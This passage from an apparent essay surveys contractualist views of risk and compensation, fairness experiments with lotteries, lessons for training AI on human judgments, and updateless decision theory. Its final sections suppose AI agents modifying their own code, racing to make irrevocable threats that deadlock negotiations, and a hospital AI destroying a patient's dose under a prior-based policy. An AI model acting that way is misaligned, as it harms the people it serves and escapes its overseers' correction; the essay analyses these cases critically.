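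### Complaints about risk and payment for harm

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. If someone plays Russian roulette on another person and the gun doesn't fire, the victim can still complain about the risk. On Suikkanen's view, people can complain ex post about both the harm they suffered and the risks they lived under. A child who dies from Vaccine 2 can complain about both her death and the 0.1% risk of it that she faced. A child with a paralysed leg can complain about both the paralysis and a policy that made it certain.

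On Rüger's scale, paralysis is a harm of 2 and death is a harm of 10. If w is the weight of a risk relative to an actual harm of the same expected size, the complaint against Vaccine 1 is 2 + 2w and the complaint against Vaccine 2 is 10 + 0.01w. The complaint against Vaccine 2 is weaker only if w is above about 4. Suikkanen claims only that some versions of the view give the right answers, but it seems odd for a risk to count four times as much as the harm itself. The complaint against Vaccine 1 also includes the same paralysis twice, once as a harm and once as a risk.

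Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, compares two ways of compensating people for risk. Ten million people who get nothing from air travel live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of serious injury from falling debris. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate him. An airline could pay that sum to each person who is injured, or pay everyone under the flight paths $0.50 in advance and give Jeb nothing more. Both schemes have an expected cost of $5 million and are worth $0.50 to each person beforehand. A risk-neutral person should prefer the advance payment if it rises to $1.

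Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb that his dollar settles the matter, and argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why it is callous. Ex ante contractualists could appeal to a general duty to help people in need. But if that duty gave Jeb as much as full compensation would, it would also remove most of his ex post complaint against flying, so the ex post view would no longer be too restrictive.

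Ex ante contractualists could also say that people dislike risk, or that money is worth more to someone who has lost an arm. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would still persuade the people at risk. Paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion. That looks absurdly wasteful, but a contractualist can't object to the total, only to the share that each contributor pays. This is therefore a serious objection to the ex ante view, at least when there are many contributors.

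Compensation helps the ex post view more. If it leaves Jeb no worse off, he has no strong complaint, and the view permits flying. This works for injuries that money can make good, but not for someone killed by the debris. Endörfer still argues that the ex post view is less restrictive than its critics think, even where compensation isn't feasible.

### Catastrophes and future people

A catastrophe that would kill everyone is the largest kind of shared risk. *Longtermists* hold that we have strong reasons to benefit people in the very far future, partly because there may be so many of them. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* that this conflicts with scepticism about adding up small claims, because future people have only weak complaints if we don't try to prevent catastrophes, on both the ex ante and the ex post view. According to a *Summary* of the paper,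 the argument depends on how uncertain we are about the effects of our actions and doesn't treat future lives as less valuable.

The table above shows how both views can lead to this result. Suppose a programme would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Ex ante, a future person's claim to it is at most a millionth as strong as a claim to be saved from certain death. Ex post, the worst-off person's claim is just as small, because either everyone benefits or nobody does. If small claims can't add up, a trillion future people have no stronger case than one. Fried notes the further difficulty that any particular future person is very unlikely to be the one our actions harm. In a later chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran concludes that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

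Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without longtermism, already supports spending much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. But cost-benefit analysis adds up small reductions in risk across many people, so a contractualist can't simply adopt it. An ex ante contractualist could support a programme that cost every living person a dollar and reduced each person's risk of death by an amount worth more than a dollar. If the same money could instead rescue one trapped miner, though, the miner's claim would be stronger than any other individual's, however many people the programme protected.

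## What people choose: experiments on lotteries and fairness

Much of the argument over Diamond's example assumes that most people would rather toss a coin for the last dose than hand it to Ann. Since the early 2000s, economists have run experiments with real money that bear on this assumption. Many use the *dictator game*, in which one player divides something between herself and another player who has no say. Sharing money makes the players' outcomes more equal, but sharing the chance of winning a single prize can only make their chances more equal, because one player will still get everything and the other nothing.

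### Giving away a chance to win

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, studied how people respond to offers. In one game, two players want to agree but prefer different agreements, and one can accept or reject the other's proposal. Adding a fair lottery to the possible proposals affected acceptances and rejections in much the same way as adding an equal division. In another game, a random draw picked the offer, and players accepted a lopsided offer more readily when the draw was unbiased. Bolton and colleagues conclude that people judge the fairness of a procedure separately from the fairness of its result. Bob is in a similar position after he loses a fair toss, although people can accept losing a toss without thinking that the toss was better than an outright gift to Ann.

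Oechssler (2026), in *Mutual agreement and procedural fairness*, has registered an experiment with seven treatments to test whether people regard a biased lottery as fair if the disadvantaged player agreed to it. The findings would be relevant to the dispute about Adam and Bill's medicines, where Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubted that agreeing to a gamble beforehand justifies its outcome.

Karni, Salmon and Sopher (2008), in *Individual sense of fairness*, turned to the person who sets the odds. They put 135 students from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Pasadena City College into groups of three. One member of each group, the decider, chose the odds of a lottery that would give one of the three a $15 prize. Deciders picked a point on a scale between two fixed lotteries, as in this example:

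| Point on the scale | Decider's chance | Second player's chance | Third player's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the decider | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Equal for the other two | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Worst for the decider | 60% | 35% | 5% |

Treating the other two equally cost the decider four percentage points, or 60 cents on average. Across six such questions, 44% of the 45 deciders' choices fell in a middle band, which contained the point of equal treatment in five of the questions. Another 36% were at or near the most selfish end. Only the first question paid out, but the deciders were not significantly more generous when the prize was hypothetical.

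Someone who judges only outcomes, and likes winning even slightly more than seeing another player win, should always take the 70%. The deciders who accepted 66% therefore seem to have cared about chances. But they gave up little, and many others gave up nothing. Men were about 30 percentage points more likely than women to make the most selfish choice, and Caltech students were more likely than Pasadena students to make it by about the same margin.

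Karni and colleagues suggest two reasons why their deciders look less generous than people who divide money. The other players saw only who won, so they couldn't tell whether the decider had chosen selfishly. The experimenters had also assigned the roles at random, so a decider could think everybody had already had a fair chance of being in charge. The second reason is a small version of Harsanyi's "great lottery of life".

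Michal Krawczyk and Fabrice Le Lec tried to remove both excuses in an experiment published in 2010 and reprinted in Le Lec's *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019). They assigned roles by order of arrival and told each recipient what the dictator had decided in the round that counted. Their 128 subjects were mostly students in Amsterdam. Each dictator had ten tokens to divide, and the meaning of a token changed between rounds. The table gives the results for rounds with equal prizes of €20. The averages cover the 35 dictators who gave something in at least one of the rounds without risk.

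| What a token gave its holder | Average number given away |
|---|---|
| €2 for certain | 2.43 |
| A 10% chance of €20, with a separate draw for each player | 1.98 |
| A 10% chance of €20, with one draw and one winner | 1.34 |

A dictator who cares only about chances should give the same number of tokens in both lotteries, since each token buys the same chance. One who cares only about outcomes should give nothing when there can be only one winner, because the result will be equally lopsided whoever wins and she would rather it favoured her. The averages fit neither prediction. Krawczyk and Le Lec classify 32% of the 35 individuals as clearly concerned with chances and 15% as clearly concerned with outcomes. Another 25% fit both descriptions, and 28% fit neither. These groups are very small, since 15% of 35 is about five people.

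Brock, Lange and Ozbay independently ran a similar experiment at the University of Maryland (*Dictating the Risk*, 2012). Each of 76 dictators had 100 tokens to divide with a recipient. On average, the dictators gave 21.1 tokens when a token was worth ten cents, 16.3 when it was a 1% chance of $10 with separate draws, and 18.2 when a single draw picked one winner. With the single draw, 43% of dictators gave away some chance of winning. Recipients had expected 15.7 tokens with the single draw and 22.7 with separate draws, so they seem to have overestimated how much the dictators cared about outcomes.

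Brock and colleagues conclude that people care about both chances and outcomes. Krawczyk and Le Lec objected in 2016 that the three averages above do not differ significantly, so a concern for chances alone could explain them. The stronger evidence for a concern with outcomes came from two tasks in which the dictator kept a sure amount of money and the recipient got only a chance of winning some. Dictators gave about 15.5 tokens in each. But someone who thinks a 1% chance of $10 is worth less than ten cents has a reason to give less in these tasks, even if she cares only about chances. A recipient who got nothing also couldn't tell whether the dictator had been mean or the draw unlucky, and people tend to give less when nobody can see what they gave. Brock and colleagues responded to these points in the same journal.

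People in three laboratories gave away chances of a prize that only one person could win, which is fairly strong evidence that people don't care only about outcomes. The evidence that they don't care only about chances is weaker, because it depends heavily on the difference between 1.98 and 1.34 tokens among 35 people who played the dictator in Amsterdam, which was only just statistically significant.

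### Putting risk on someone else

In another task, Brock and colleagues fixed both players' average payoff at $5 and let the dictator choose how to split the risk between them. At one extreme, the dictator took $5 for certain and the recipient faced an even gamble between nothing and $10. At the other, their positions were reversed. In the middle, each faced an even gamble between $2.50 and $7.50.

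On a scale from 0, where the dictator bore all the risk, to 100, where the recipient did, the average choice was 48. Recipients had expected 66. About 22% of dictators chose the exact middle, and 16% took all the risk themselves. Taking the risk isn't necessarily generous, because some people enjoy a gamble. But dictators who had given more money in the ordinary game tended to choose closer to the middle, as one would expect if they wanted to equalise the players' positions.

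Earlier findings on how people treat risks to others are mixed. Krawczyk and Le Lec describe two studies from 2008 in which people would pay to make their own payoff less variable but not somebody else's. Brock and colleagues report that in a 2010 study by Bolton and Ockenfels, people choosing between a safe and a risky option tended to be more cautious when the risk also fell on another person. They preferred a risky option, however, to one that was certain to be unfair. Perhaps people avoid exposing others to risk when it costs them little, but won't pay to protect them.

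The results suggest that people see a difference between two options with the same average payoff when the options place the risk on different people. They don't settle the contractualists' dispute about the three vaccines, because the laboratory players stood to lose a few dollars rather than a leg or their lives.

### Deciding again after the draw

The dictators in these experiments chose only before a draw. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) let people choose afterwards as well. Participants first took risks with money and then decided how to distribute the results. Many looked only at the opportunities people had had, but most favoured some redistribution once they knew who had won and lost. Many also distinguished between inequalities due to luck and those due to different choices. Impartial spectators and participants with money at stake had similar views.

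Machina's mother would not have redistributed anything after a fair draw, but her treat, unlike money, could not be shared. So someone who takes a little money from a lucky gambler need not think that the hospital should take the dose from Bob after he has won it.

Andreoni and colleagues removed both the decision-maker's own stake and the possibility of sharing the prize. At the University of California, San Diego, 702 subjects across all versions of the experiment divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. The subjects saw photographs of the families but did not know which was family A and which was family B, so they had no reason to favour either. A computer had already assigned 10 of the 20 tickets, and the subject assigned the other 10. The experimenters then drew one ticket, and the family that held it stood to receive a $10 donation.

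When the computer gave all ten of its tickets to family A, most subjects gave their own ten to family B, so that each family had an even chance. In a surprise second decision, the experimenters later told a subject that the winning ticket was one of hers, without saying which, and asked her to confirm or change her allocation. Family A's tickets from the computer were now worthless. The most common response was to give five of the subject's tickets to each family.

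This gives family A more than an equal chance overall:

- With probability ½, the winning ticket is one of the computer's, and family A wins.
- With probability ½, it is one of the subject's. After she splits her tickets, family A wins half the time.

Family A's overall chance is therefore

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

and family B's is only ¼. If the subject had kept her first allocation, each family would have had an even chance. The imbalance is smaller when the computer's allocation is less extreme. If it gives family A k of its ten tickets, a subject who later splits her own equally leaves that family with a chance of k/20 + ¼, or 65% when k is 8.

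Andreoni and colleagues observed 478 pairs of first and final decisions in their four main versions. In the most common pattern, 44.3% of the pairs, the subject first equalised the families' overall chances and then switched to splitting the live tickets equally. In 17.2%, the subject equalised the overall chances and kept that allocation, as a resolute chooser would. The rest followed other patterns.

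Experience with the task did not remove the pattern. Some subjects began with rounds in which they chose only after learning that one of their tickets had won. Compared with people who chose before the draw, these subjects were 34 percentage points less likely to equalise the overall chances and 35 points more likely to split their tickets equally. When they later had to choose before the draw, most equalised the overall chances, but they went back to splitting their tickets equally after learning that one had won.

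#### A larger prize for a less equal chance

Someone who evaluates ex post thinks every allocation of the tickets is equally good, because one deserving family will win regardless. She might divide the tickets evenly only because she has to divide them somehow. To test for this, Andreoni and colleagues offered 72 other subjects a larger donation if all their tickets went to the family to which they had given fewer. This would have made the families' overall chances less equal. Subjects refused an extra ten cents in 75% of these decisions and an extra $5 in 47%.

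The second refusal is striking because accepting would have given the winning family $15 instead of $10 whichever ticket came up. Since the families are equally deserving, state dominance favours accepting. The extra $5 plays the same role as the biscuit in the argument against Diamond, but is half the size of the original prize. In almost half of these decisions, then, subjects showed a Diamond preference strong enough to give up a third of the money a poor family could have received. A subject who counts unfairness as part of the outcome, as Broome does, could refuse without violating state dominance, but only if she thought the unfairness mattered at least as much as the $5.

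### Why people change their allocation

Andreoni and colleagues compare two main explanations for the switch. The subjects may care about how chances are distributed and recalculate them after each piece of news, which would make them dynamically inconsistent, like the AI that keeps tossing its coin. Or they may follow a simple rule of equal treatment, using whatever they now control to make two people equal when luck has left them unequal. This rule would lead them to compensate family B before the draw and split the live tickets afterwards. They would be applying the same rule both times, so they would not have abandoned a plan.

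The explanations predict different behavior in two further choices. Andreoni and colleagues let some subjects give up the later decision in advance and asked others to write instructions for it before they had any news.

| If the subject | Giving up the later decision | Instructions in case her ticket wins |
|---|---|---|
| recalculates chances and foresees that she will | Wants to | Keep the first allocation |
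| treats people equally at each moment | Wants to keep the decision | Split the tickets equally |
| is resolute about equal overall chances | Doesn't mind | Keep the first allocation |

#### The demand for commitment

In the first test, 72 subjects spent four rounds learning what they tended to do after the news. In each of the next four rounds, they could commit themselves to their first allocation. They preferred commitment 40.6% of the time, preferred flexibility 30.2% of the time, and had no preference the remaining 29.2% of the time. This seems to support the idea that people know they are inconsistent and want to protect their original plan.

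But subjects who had twice switched from equal overall chances to an equal split chose commitment only 17% of the time and flexibility more than half the time. Those who had never changed an allocation chose commitment more than 65% of the time, although they had no change of mind to prevent. Andreoni and colleagues think many of these subjects just wanted to avoid the nuisance of entering the same answer twice. When subjects chose flexibility, they used it in 85% of the decisions they could revise.

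Most of these preferences were strong enough to outweigh a small bonus. In a separate group of 79, roughly 80% of those who had chosen either commitment or flexibility refused to give it up for another 25 cents on the prize.

#### Contingent plans

In the second, more revealing test, 46 subjects said before the draw what the experimenters should do with their tickets if one of those tickets won. They had technically already answered this question, because the first allocation specifies who wins for every ticket. Someone who wants equal overall chances should therefore repeat it. Yet 57% of the instructions were for an equal split, and only 16% were for equal overall chances. In one of the main versions, subjects who decided after learning that one of their tickets had won made almost the same choices, at 53% and 15%.

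People who write such instructions can be dynamically consistent, but they violate reduction, whereas Machina's mother gives up separability. Before the draw, the instruction writers reject a 75% chance for family A when the ticket counts make that chance obvious, but they accept the same chance when it results from an instruction about what to do later.

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for the simple rule. They call this preference "naive deontological", meaning that people judge an act by whether it follows a rule. The subjects' written explanations fit this conclusion. Almost everyone who switched from one kind of equality to the other wrote that they were trying to equalise the chances both times. Some explained the second decision with "Same as before", and none mentioned any tension between the two decisions.

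#### Other readings

The subjects may also have said nothing about the tension because they made a simple mistake. A subject who never worked out that family A would end up with a 75% chance would write the same instructions and give the same explanation. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that people often struggle with two-stage lotteries, but reply that the close match between plans and later choices suggests that subjects understood the situation they were planning for. They also found a similar pattern in an easier task, where subjects divided a sum of money and a coin decided whether to use their division or a fixed one. This evidence makes confusion less likely, but a subject could understand what will happen if her ticket wins and still not combine it with what will happen if it loses.

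Subjects might also divide tickets equally because of how they value probabilities. If going from no chance to a half chance matters more to a subject than going from a half chance to certainty, she will divide tickets equally even if she never compares the families' expected utilities. The ticket experiment can't separate this attitude from a direct concern about unequal prospects. Results from the money-dividing task suggest that some people may have one and some the other.

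Asking subjects to confirm an allocation may itself prompt some changes, because they may assume the experimenter expects a new answer. Andreoni and colleagues worded the request neutrally to limit this effect. A desire to please the experimenter also would not explain why so many subjects moved to exactly five tickets each.

The subjects had nothing to gain, so self-interest can't explain their choices, but the result covers only people without a stake in the outcome. An earlier study by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen, which Andreoni and colleagues mention, gave both players a stake and found that they revised their choices at only a modest rate. Self-interest complicates the comparison, because a player who has just won benefits from judging the original plan fair.

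If voters behave like the ticket subjects, they may undo their own policies. In one of Andreoni and colleagues' examples, a society first decides that health insurance is fair as long as everyone can buy it at a fair price while healthy. Some people decline and then fall ill. Voters now think it's unfair that these people can't afford cover, so they ban insurers from charging more for existing conditions. The voters believed in equal treatment both times, but the ban removes much of the reason to buy insurance early.

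### What a model would learn from these choices

Developers often train AI systems on human judgments or decisions, and the ticket experiment shows how much can depend on when they collect them. If a developer asks people to assign tickets before the draw, about two thirds of the answers will equalise the families' overall chances, so a model trained on them will learn to make up for family A's head start. If the developer instead asks only people who know that one of their own tickets has won, the most common answer will be an equal split, and the model will learn to ignore the head start. Even if both models reproduce their training examples accurately, they will differ on whether to count a chance that has come to nothing.

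A third developer might train a model on both sets of answers. The model could learn to equalise overall chances before the draw and split live tickets after it. If it then controlled the whole process, it would give family A a 75% chance and the other family 25%, even though every training example might look fair to the person who supplied it. Testing the model separately on decisions before and after the draw would not reveal the problem. The developer would have to calculate each family's overall chance across the complete sequence.

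The contents of the records also matter. In *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) describe a decision by the case, the rule applied to it, and the outcome. They note that ex ante standards of fairness usually concern the rule, while ex post standards usually concern the outcome in a given case. Two principles can permit the same outcomes in every case and still differ on which decisions are acceptable. For example, a good result from a bad rule that happened to work this time can satisfy "the outcome must be Pareto-optimal" but not "the rule must be Pareto-efficient." A model that learns only from pairs of cases and outcomes can never tell two such principles apart, even if its training covers every possible case.

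Abramowitz and Mattei work with rules that involve no chance, but the hospital's records could lose information in the same way. If the staff record only that two patients needed the dose and Ann received it, a reader can't tell whether she won a fair coin toss or the staff decided to favour her. Thousands of such records could show that Ann and Bob were treated about equally often without showing whether anyone ever tossed a coin. To teach a model the difference, a developer would need records of how the staff chose, or judgments about the procedures themselves. The ticket experiment provides such judgments, because subjects set the odds directly.

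Even perfect records would only describe what people do. About half of the dictators in Amsterdam kept everything for themselves, and hardly anyone would take that as a reason to build a selfish AI. Developers who discard selfish answers and keep the ones about fairness are using a moral standard they did not get from the data. Similarly, 44.3% of decisions followed the pattern of switching from equal chances to an equal split. This shows that some people think this way and is a reason to take the pattern seriously, but it doesn't show that the pattern is right.

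Better questions could still make human judgments more useful. A developer could show people the whole ticket problem, tell them that splitting the live tickets equally gives family A a 75% chance overall, and ask whether they want to change anything. If most of them went back to their first allocation, the switch would look like an arithmetic mistake that a model should not copy. If they kept the equal split, the developer would learn that people value equal treatment at each moment even when it leads to unequal chances overall. Surveying more people would not settle whether they are right to do so, because that is a moral question.

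## Choosing a policy without updating: decision theory for AI since 2009

Many of the ticket subjects changed their allocation once they learned that one of their own tickets had won. Some AI theorists want to build agents that cannot do this. They propose *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses a policy, a complete rule for how to act on anything it might observe. The agent finds the policy that is best by its prior, the probabilities it held before it received any evidence, and then follows it.

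The theory grew out of two posts on LessWrong, an online forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov published a puzzle there on 19 March, and Wei Dai published a general rule on 13 August. Philosophers had already explored similar ideas. Soares and Fallenstein mention in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies.

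### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a predictor called Omega that never lies and knows what anyone would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 after tails. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

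| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value by the prior | Value once you know it was tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses you $100. Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. You will never meet Omega again, and no version of you in a parallel world is collecting the $10,000. You also could not have bound yourself beforehand, for example by signing a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing.

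Omega doesn't have to be infallible. If it predicts correctly with probability r, paying has a prior expected value of 5,000r − 50 and refusing has one of 5,000(1 − r), so paying is the better policy whenever r is above 0.505.

The last two columns of the table correspond to two decision rules:

- Updating: after observing o, choose the action a that maximises Σ P(w | o, a) · U(w).
- Updateless: choose the policy π that maximises Σ P(w | π) · U(w), then do π(o).

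Here w is a complete history of the world, U(w) is its utility, and P gives its probability. After tails, the updating agent gives no weight to the histories in which the coin landed heads, so it refuses to pay. The updateless agent still gives those histories half the weight, so it pays.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents following either of the two leading theories of rational choice would refuse to pay. *Causal decision theory* judges an act by what it causes, and *evidential decision theory* judges it by what one should expect on learning that one had done it. But the same agents would agree to pay if asked early enough, so both theories are dynamically inconsistent.

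### How an updateless agent uses information

Despite the name, an updateless agent can learn. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, the agent states the probability that it will be red, and it scores better the more accurate its probabilities are. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those that remain. After one red ball has been drawn, the agent says 4/9, just as an updating agent would.

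The two rules differ only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens after another. In the mugging, the agent's response to tails determines what Omega pays after heads.

Dai describes the agent as a program that takes its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that may run the agent in several places. In the mugging, one is the actual decision after tails and the other is Omega's prediction after heads. The agent considers the effects of an output in all of them. To estimate these effects, it must reason about what would happen if its own program returned something different, and Dai left this as an open problem. Five years later, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of this reasoning.

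Dai's original rule chose the best output for each input separately, which can go wrong. In LessWrong's example, an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If it expects its counterpart to take $10, it should take $10 too, and the counterpart may reason in the same way. Dai therefore revised the rule so that the agent chooses its responses to all inputs together, and it then always takes the $20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f under the revised rule as

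EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability that history E would occur if the agent followed f. The agent finds the best f without using any input, and only then looks up its response to the input it has received.

Unlike a resolute chooser, who carries out a plan she made earlier, an updateless agent carries out the plan it would have made before the coin landed, even if the agent was built only afterward.

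### Why build an agent like this?

Soares and Fallenstein observe that an agent that selects policies can always choose to respond to its observations as an updating agent would, and will do so whenever that policy is best by its prior. An updating agent can't always imitate a policy selector, so the policy selector never does worse, judged by the prior. This is correct, but a critic of the theory will deny that the prior is the right standard once the agent knows more.

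Their example of blackmail is harder to dismiss. An AI has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who can predict its behaviour has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each. The researcher plans to release the virus and then demand $100 million to deactivate it, but only if confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, an updating AI pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless AI would refuse to pay, so the researcher never releases it.

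Unlike the payer in Nesov's puzzle, the AI that refuses blackmail loses nothing in the actual world as long as the researcher predicts correctly. If the researcher mistakenly releases the virus against an AI that will refuse, with probability e, refusing costs $150e million on average, which is less than $100 million if e is below ⅔. But when the mistake happens, the AI must lose $150 million when it could have lost only $100 million by paying.

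An updating AI could try to solve the problem by binding itself in advance. According to LessWrong, dynamically inconsistent AI systems have an incentive to modify themselves, which is risky. An updateless agent already acts the way it would have wanted to commit itself to acting, so it doesn't need contracts or changes to its code.

Self-modification can also fail if the researcher copied the AI's original code before the AI could change it, and uses the copy to predict what the AI will do. An AI that follows causal decision theory thinks nothing it does now can affect the copy, so it sees no benefit in committing itself to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the AI might even pay $49 million to avoid such a commitment. It expects the blackmail to come anyway, and $49 million plus the $100 million ransom is still less than the $150 million it would lose by refusing.

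In a variant of the mugging that removes the sacrifice, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. Someone who would pay either way gains $9,900 for certain, and someone who refuses gains nothing. This favours paying, but an agent may not need to be updateless to do it. If you expect to treat heads and tails alike, your choice now is strong evidence of what you would have done after the other result, so an evidential decision theorist would pay.

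### In defence of updating

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, argues that an agent should use everything it knows when it acts. The post considers a case in which updating seems to guarantee a loss. Researchers toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. After heads, they wake her once. After tails, they wake her twice, and she doesn't remember the first time when she wakes again. They offer her one bet before she sleeps and another each time she wakes. With one choice of stakes, the payoffs are:

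| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before sleeping | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet on waking | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| Both | −$2 | −$2 |

Before sleeping, Beauty values the first bet at ½ × 17 − ½ × 14 = $1.50 and accepts it. On waking, she may give tails a probability of ⅔ because there are more awakenings after tails. She also expects to make the same decision each time she wakes, so she values the second bet at ⅔ × 12 − ⅓ × 19 ≈ $1.67. She accepts that too, and loses $2 on the two bets together however the coin landed. An updateless Beauty would accept only the first bet.

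DiGiovanni replies that Beauty should commit herself to refusing the second bet if she can. If she can't, then when she wakes she is choosing whether to take a single bet, no longer between packages of bets, and by her current beliefs the bet is a good one. The same reasoning applies to Omega's game. An agent that can commit itself before the toss should do so, but an agent that first hears of the game after tails should keep its $100, because the world in which the coin landed heads "simply doesn't exist". DiGiovanni concedes that this won't persuade someone who takes it as basic that decisions should be best according to some prior.

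An obvious response is that people who pay Omega end up richer on average. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects this way of judging an act. In his example, a predictor always puts $1,000 in one transparent box, and puts $1 million in a second transparent box if it expects you to take only that one. Whatever you see in the boxes, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second, so Schwarz considers it the rational choice. Nearly everyone who takes only the second box leaves with a million, but on his view this is because the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

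DiGiovanni (2026) argues more generally, in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, that asking which theory performs best can't settle the dispute, because the theories disagree about what it means to perform well under uncertainty. People who pay Omega do better on average across heads and tails, but refusers do better among those for whom the coin landed tails. DiGiovanni adds that a strong feeling about which option to choose is not itself a reason to choose it. This applies equally to people who find paying absurd and people who find it obviously right. However, refusers do have a reason, which is that paying benefits nobody who exists.

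### Which prior?

Updateless agents with different priors can make opposite choices. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game, the policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. An updating agent doesn't need to know p once Omega has appeared.

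Other commenters replied that Omega is the one standing in front of you, and that the chance of meeting No-mega is still tiny. But an updateless agent can't use Omega's appearance to dismiss No-mega. It needs a prior that already makes Omega much more likely than No-mega, and it is hard to say what evidence would support one prior over another before the agent has observed anything.

The policy must also account for con artists, since anyone can claim to be an honest predictor and ask for $100. If h is the prior probability of meeting a real one and c is the probability of meeting a con artist with the same story, the paying policy is worth 4,950h − 100c, so it is worthwhile only if con artists are less than 49.5 times as likely as honest predictors. An AI with a reputation for paying would soon attract more con artists, which would raise c.

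In the comments on DiGiovanni's 2024 post, Dai asked when an agent should fix its prior. DiGiovanni had said that an agent that makes itself updateless should use the prior it has at that moment. Dai pointed out that such an agent could then reason that its fifteen-year-old self would have done the same with an even earlier prior, had it known about updatelessness, and that it might as well act as if this had happened. DiGiovanni answered that this would correct a mistake only from the perspective of a hypothetical earlier self, a perspective the present agent does not share.

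The drawback of going back further is that an agent at the very beginning knows little about physics, people, predictors or mathematics. Omega can exploit its ignorance of mathematics by replacing the coin with a question such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may give each answer a probability of ½. If it then calculates the digit and still pays, it gives up money for a gain in a world that was never possible. If it refuses because of the calculation, it has started to update, and we need an explanation of why it may respond to a calculation but not to a coin.

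### Commitment races

The dependence on priors is most dangerous when several such agents interact. Suppose two AI systems negotiate over how to divide resources, and each can either insist on the larger share or yield.

| | The other yields | The other insists |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2 | 1 |
| Insist | 3 | 0 |

If one agent waits to see what the other does and then makes its best response, the other has an incentive to insist, and the agent that waited will yield and get 1. Suppose instead that each agent's prior assigns a 60% chance that the other will yield to an irrevocable commitment to insist. Committing then has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 from yielding. If both agents reason this way, both commit and get nothing.

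AI theorists call this a *commitment race*. Thinking can be as risky as waiting, because an agent that thinks carefully about its opponent may realize that the opponent will not back down and that its own best response is to yield. Given its prior beliefs, the agent may therefore see committing before thinking further as the better choice, and could bind itself permanently after a few seconds of crude reasoning.

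Defenders of updatelessness argue that an updateless agent need not avoid information. Its policy can tell it to learn more and respond to what it learns, and it will adopt such a policy whenever its prior favours doing so. This is right, but the agent still has to decide which information to respond to before it has that information. If it looked first and then decided whether to use what it saw, an opponent could exploit that procedure too. Two agents with different priors may also choose to respond to different information and so fail to coordinate.

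As a partial remedy, an agent could respond to an opponent who insists by insisting 40% of the time. The opponent then expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, less than the 2 it would get if both yielded, so a rational opponent that foresees this will not insist. But the agents must agree on what division is fair, or each may punish the other for a demand the other considers fair. Another partial remedy is to ignore observations but respond to the results of calculations. The agent then has no reason to avoid thinking, but it will refuse to pay Omega when the bet is on a digit of pi.

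Updating agents can also end up in commitment races, since any agent that can bind itself may want to do so first. But an updating agent without a commitment device can't get locked into a disastrous threat. At worst it will be exploited, which in this game is worth 1, compared with 0 for deadlock.

### When the loss falls on somebody else

Commenters on Nesov's post soon proposed versions with higher stakes. In one, Omega would have explained how to build a safe AI if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, and Omega asks you to murder 15 people. One commenter agreed to do it, assuming Omega was trustworthy. Another objected that anyone who believes they face this choice has more likely gone insane. An AI that received such a message should similarly suspect deception, but the moral question of what it should do if the message is true remains.

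In the original puzzle, the same person loses $100 after tails or gains $10,000 after heads under the policy of paying. She expects to do better under that policy, so the ex ante Pareto principle supports it. Suppose instead that after tails Omega asks the hospital's AI to destroy Ann's dose. After heads, Omega gives ten doses to patients in another town, but only if the AI would have destroyed Ann's dose after tails. An AI that adds up benefits using the prior values complying at ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 doses more than refusing. If the coin lands tails, it therefore destroys Ann's dose, and no patient benefits.

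The AI could tell Ann that the other patients were as likely to benefit as she was to lose, which would have been a serious argument before the toss. But the policy only lowered Ann's prospects, so the AI can't say that it served her interests too. Even if the prize would have gone to Ann, Frick's decomposition test would forbid destroying her dose, because the AI could not justify that step to her at the time. This objection to updatelessness seems stronger than the complaint about a lost $100, because people may gamble their own money on behalf of selves who turn out not to exist, but an agent that acts for others must justify its choices to the people who do exist.

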